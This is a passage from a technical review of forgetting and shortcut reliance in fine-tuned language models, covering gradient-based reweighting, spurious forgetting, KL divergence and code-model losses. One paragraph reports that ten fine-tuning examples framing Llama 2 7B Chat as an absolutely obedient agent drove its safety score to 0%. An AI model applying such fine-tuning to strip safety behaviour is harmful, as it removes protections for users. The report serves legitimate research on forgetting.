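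Two tasks involved operations on strings of bits or letters, such as flipping every bit or reversing the letters. The gap grew in both as the training prompts included more examples. It persisted on the bit tasks when all the models had the same 128 examples at test time, so the longer test prompts were not the cause.

One of the other two tasks was to add amounts to the digits of a number, and the other was to shift every digit by the same amount. In both, digits wrapped around after 9. Reliance did not grow steadily on either task, although it changed on the shifting task with the largest number of examples.

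Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that models come to rely on examples only when the examples offer a simpler way to solve the task. They measured simplicity indirectly, using the average gradient size during training. This average fell as they added examples to the bit and letter tasks, but did not fall significantly on the number tasks.

This is weak evidence about simplicity. By the 1 − p rule, gradients shrink whenever the correct answer becomes more probable, so smaller gradients may mean only that the examples were helping. The researchers also trained the models for 25 epochs on the bit and letter tasks but 10 on the number tasks, which could have contributed to the difference. Because the models were trained from scratch, the experiment shows which strategy a model learns, but not whether it loses one it already had.

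### Reducing the influence of shortcut examples

If some training examples mainly teach a shortcut, a developer could reduce their influence. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to identify such examples from their gradients. Their method, *shortcut-aware reasoning training*, uses a small validation set whose answers follow the rule the model should learn.

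The method looks for two warning signs. One is that an example pushes the model in a different direction from the validation set. If g_s is the example's gradient and g_V is the average gradient of the validation set, their agreement is:

A = cos(g_s, g_V)

A value of 1 means that both push in the same direction, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative value means that they conflict. The other warning sign is that most of the example's gradient comes from the final answer and little comes from the reasoning steps. R is the answer's share of the total gradient size. With the settings that Cao and colleagues chose, the shortcut score and the example's weight in training are:

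S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

weight = exp(−3S)

An example with A = 0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Its weight is exp(−1.2), so it has about 30% of its normal influence.

The method also changes the direction of some gradients. When A is below 0.3, it removes the part of the example's gradient that lies along the validation gradient. This makes sense if the two gradients conflict, but when A is between 0 and 0.3 they agree slightly, so the method removes the part that would have helped. When R is above 0.5, it also halves the part of the gradient that comes from the answer.

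Cao and colleagues tested this on a model with 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks. One task asked whether the sum of two numbers was at least 10. In 70% of the training examples, the given answer depended only on whether the first number was at least 5. For 6 + 1, this shortcut gives "yes" although the correct answer is "no". The other 30% followed the true rule.

Averaged over the three tasks, the results were:

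| Training method | Accuracy when the shortcut is right | Accuracy when the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Lower weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Changed gradients only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Both | 92.5% | 87.9% |

The combination worked far better than either part alone, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper lists only 87.6% and 74.2% for the same settings in its search for the best ones.

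The validation set may also explain some of the success. It contained 500 examples that all followed the true rule, almost as many as the 600 in the training set. Cao and colleagues don't report how well ordinary training would have done with those 500 examples added.

These tasks also differ from training with correct hints because the shortcut gave the wrong answer on some training examples, whereas a correctly marked buggy line or a supporting document leads to the right answer. To detect reliance on correct hints, the validation set would need examples where the hint was missing or wrong. A developer who had such examples could also add them to the training data, which is simpler and worked for Shen and colleagues.

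## Whether the lost ability is erased or only unused

When a fine-tuned model loses an ability, training may have erased it from the weights or left it there unused. Experiments with invented facts show that a model can seem to lose almost everything it had learned while most of it is still stored. They also show a slower loss that looks permanent.

The two explanations make different predictions:

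| | The ability is erased | The ability is unused |
|---|---|---|
| A different prompt | The model still fails | Some prompt brings back the right answer |
| A little retraining on other examples | Few lost items return | Most lost items return quickly |

The retraining has to leave out the lost items, because otherwise it could teach them again. This test works best with arbitrary facts, since one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. With a skill such as program repair, retraining on other bugs might teach the skill again, so a quick recovery is weaker evidence that the skill survived.

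### Old answers that come back

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2023 that a tuned model often misidentifies the task it has been given. For example, a model tuned to write summaries might summarise a maths problem that it could have solved. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) explains their idea by describing a language model as a mixture of different ways of responding. On this view, forgetting happens when the model uses the wrong one, and a carefully chosen prompt can undo it. The chat-template results of Wang and colleagues fit this idea, since all their tuned models did better without the template.

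In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used retraining to test whether a lost ability was erased or only unused. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

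To check whether the model still had the old facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they started from the model at step 150, and to 96% when they started from the end of the fine-tuning. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them. They call such a loss *spurious forgetting*.

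They also report that Llama 2 7B Chat's safety score fell from 100% to 0% after training on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent, then rose to about 99% after training on ten refusals. This is weaker evidence, because the ten refusals might have taught the model to refuse everything. The score would not reveal this, since it depends only on how the model answers harmful requests.

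Keeping some old questions in the new training prevented much of the loss. With 20% of the old data mixed in, the model answered 76.9% of the old questions correctly, against 11.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Without any old data, freezing the bottom layers of the network worked best, with 44.2% correct. All three models answered more than 99% of the new questions correctly.

### A shared shift and a slow erosion

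In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how old facts can disappear and return. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers never overlapped. For example, if Boston was a possible home town in group A, nobody in group B came from there. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers came from the same set as group B's. Recall of group A's facts collapsed, partly recovered even though the training never included them again, and then slowly declined.

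Palit and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simpler network, where a vector called a key represents each question:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is the part that all questions share, eᵢ is the part specific to one fact, and α sets the size of the shared part. During fine-tuning, the network's internal state h for an old fact changes at a rate of roughly:

dh/dt = −α δ̄

Here δ̄ is the average gradient that the new facts produce. The formula doesn't depend on which old fact is involved, so the states for all the old facts move in the same direction. Since every new answer comes from group B's half, this movement raises the scores of group B's answers to every question.

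Suppose the right answer is Boston, which is in group A's half of the cities and has a logit of 8. The next-highest logit in that half is 5, and the highest in group B's half is 4. If the shift adds 6 to the logit of every city in group B's half, the highest there becomes 10 and the model answers wrongly. But Boston still has the highest logit in its own half, and subtracting the 6 restores the right answer.

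The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each internal state to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the part that identifies each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, so training reduces it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact keep building up and cause the lasting decline.

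When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the logits, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They ran a similar test on OLMo 2 1B, a released language model, by removing the strongest direction from each weight update. This restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new facts.

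Without the edit, OLMo recovered old facts only when the new facts paired invented people with random answers, not when they paired real products with their makers. The kind of product gives a clue to the maker, so Palit and colleagues think the shared shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. A hint that is always correct might have a similar effect, but they did not test hints.

An older explanation is that fine-tuning damages the network's features, meaning its internal representation of an input. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2022 that full fine-tuning can distort pre-trained features when it starts with a new, random output layer. The early updates adapt the features to that layer, and the model then does worse on unfamiliar inputs. This explanation applies less directly to language models, which normally keep their output layer.

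Other researchers have checked old features with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. Palit and colleagues note that probes can often solve old tasks that the network's output no longer solves. A successful probe shows that the information is still present, but not that any prompt would bring it out.

### The skills that fell most

Forgetting affects some skills much more than others. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned four instruction-following models on new documents and tested seven older abilities. One set of documents contained 5,000 invented news stories that contradicted what the models knew. The table gives some of the scores for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent:

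| Version | Following instructions | Maths | Code | Mixed reasoning | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 57.2 | 27.4 | 56.1 | 49.5 | – |
| Base model (before the news stories) | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 | 53.7 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 | 52.3 | 40.9 |
| Ordinary, learning rate chosen to limit losses | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 | 53.6 | 36.3 |
| Context distillation | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 | 54.1 | 44.2 |

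Instruction following, maths and code fell most, and they had also improved most after pre-training. Across the seven tests, the earlier gain and the later loss correlated at 0.83 for this model, 0.94 and 0.98 for two others, and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pre-trained behaviour.

A return to pre-trained behaviour doesn't explain every result. It should have raised Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, because the pre-trained version had scored 47.4%. Instead, the score fell from 34.7% to 26.9%. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not try to recover the lost skills with other prompts or brief retraining, so their results don't show whether the skills were erased.

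The proposed remedy, *context distillation*, uses two copies of the model. A frozen copy reads the start of a document and predicts the next sentence. The second copy is trained to match those predictions without seeing the earlier text. The second copy therefore has to store the missing information in its weights, which would be less necessary if the prompt contained a hint.

### Distance from the base model

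Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than SFT. Chen and colleagues compared the two on three tasks, using correct answers from a larger model for SFT. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
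|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting mainly because it trains a model on its own current answers. Chen and colleagues had smaller and larger Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the training data, then used the correct ones for SFT. The models forgot little or nothing. Using only answers the models had written before training did not give this protection. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the models learned less of the new task.

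Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that forgetting depends on how far the tuned model's answers move from those of the base model. They measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

For a prompt x, π₀ gives the base model's probability for each possible output y, and π gives the tuned model's. The result is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues average it over prompts from the new task, so they need no data from earlier tasks.

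Two models can be equally accurate and still be at different distances from the base model. Suppose answers A and B are both correct and C is wrong:

| | A | B | C | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| Tuned model 1 | 85% | 14% | 1% | 0.78 |
| Tuned model 2 | 5% | 94% | 1% | 2.29 |

Reinforcement learning tends to produce something like model 1, because the base model already writes A often and training rewards doing so. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all give B would produce something like model 2.

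In a small image-recognition experiment, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a model on the set of correct labels closest to the base model's own predictions, it forgot even less than a model trained with reinforcement learning. In language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

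Later results are less consistent. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold. Padmanabhan and colleagues calculated eight correlations between KL divergence and the loss of instruction-following or maths ability, which ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Three of the four correlations for the biomedical documents were negative. But each correlation is based on only six data points, too few to distinguish any of these values from zero.

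Even if larger shifts from the base model's answers reliably came with greater losses of ability, that would not show whether an ability was erased. A model's answers can shift far because it lost a skill or because it now responds differently. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not yet know why larger shifts do more damage.

### Code problems that only one version solves

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, counted individual gains and losses in code models. They compared pre-trained models with the instruction-tuned versions that the same developers had released. Some tests asked for code to fill a gap, much like the repair prompts that hid the buggy line. Others asked the model to write a function or method from a description. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

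| Test | Only base solves | Only tuned solves | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFIM, fill a gap | 2,144 | 1,868 | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| ClassEval, fill in one line | 197 | 69 | 79.9% | 74.9% |
| ClassEval, write a method | 9 | 100 | 35.9% | 58.3% |
| BigCodeBench, write a function | 97 | 175 | 39.7% | 46.5% |

On BigCodeBench, the tuned model failed 97 of the roughly 450 problems that the base model had solved, or about 21%, even though its total score rose. On SAFIM, its score fell by less than two points, but it failed more than 2,000 items that the base model had solved.

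Chang and colleagues also categorized 50 failures from each model on each test. In a gap-filling version of HumanEval, unnecessary extra code accounted for 10% of the base Qwen model's failures and 48% of the tuned model's. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the share rose from 42% to 94% after tuning. A model that fills the gap correctly and then keeps writing can still produce the missing code, but no longer stops where the gap ends.

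Some of these losses may therefore come from a change in how the model responds. To confirm this, the researchers would have to cut off the extra code and rerun the tests. They also sampled from all failures, not only from items the model had solved before fine-tuning. Extra code explains little on the ClassEval line-filling test, where it accounted for 4% of the tuned Qwen model's failures. However, that test rejects any line that differs from the original, even if it works.

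Chang and colleagues also did the instruction tuning themselves, in two stages, and tested the model after different amounts of data. The base model scored 48.0% on SAFIM. The tuned model scored 37.4% with 40% of the second dataset, but 50.9% with 80%. This pattern is hard to explain if tuning steadily erases the gap-filling skill.

### New facts that depend on the prompt

Two studies from 2026 show that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it when the prompt changes. Both concern facts the model learned during fine-tuning, so they are not evidence about abilities it had before.

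Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of a small model the same capitals of invented countries, using the same sentences, such as "The capital of X is Y." Earlier, one copy had seen other capitals only in sentences like these, while the other had also seen them in questions, instructions and labelled entries.

Both copies almost always completed "The capital of X is" correctly. The copy with varied earlier training was also right 97.7% of the time on "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen in training, while the other was never right. Training the weaker copy four times as long on the new facts did not help. But when Jang and colleagues replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from the familiar sentence, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The weaker copy had therefore learned the facts but could not use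 them when the request was worded in the unfamiliar form.

Recall can also depend on the text around a fact. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models trained on whole passages were worse at recalling facts from later in the passage. Adding the preceding text to the prompt almost restored the probability of the right answer, even though that text did not contain the answer. Training on separate sentences instead slightly improved recall of the later facts but harmed recall of the earlier ones.

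These results suggest that a model always trained with a hint just before the answer may come to depend on that hint as a cue for what it has learned, even when it could work out the answer from the rest of the prompt.

### A test for items lost after tuning with hints

The 25 HumanEval-Java bugs that CodeGen-6B could fix only before tuning would be a good place to test both explanations. Starting from the tuned model in the 2023 study's archive, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

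1. **Hide the buggy line.** Run the tuned model on the 25 bugs with its usual prompt, but without the comment that shows the faulty code. Any repairs that return point to over-reliance on that line.
2. **Change the prompt.** Give the remaining bugs to the tuned model in the format that worked before tuning, then in prompts with a few solved repairs. Try the same prompts on bugs that neither version fixed, to see how many repairs the extra attempts produce anyway.
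3. **Retrain briefly.** Train the tuned model on a few newly written programs with planted bugs, without showing the faulty lines. Then test it on the lost bugs and on bugs of similar difficulty that the base model never fixed. If the lost bugs return much more often, the ability probably survived. If both groups improve equally, the retraining may have taught a new skill.
4. **Remove the hint from the original training.** Tune another copy of the base model on the same data without the buggy lines, and repeat the first three steps on the bugs it loses. If it has just as many losses that nothing reverses, the hint did not cause them.

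The last step matters because Macháček and colleagues found large losses in models that never saw the buggy line. The experimenter could also remove the strongest direction from each weight update, as Palit and colleagues did, and compare the result with that of removing a random direction. If the model still couldn't fix a bug after all this, its ability to fix that bug may well have been erased.
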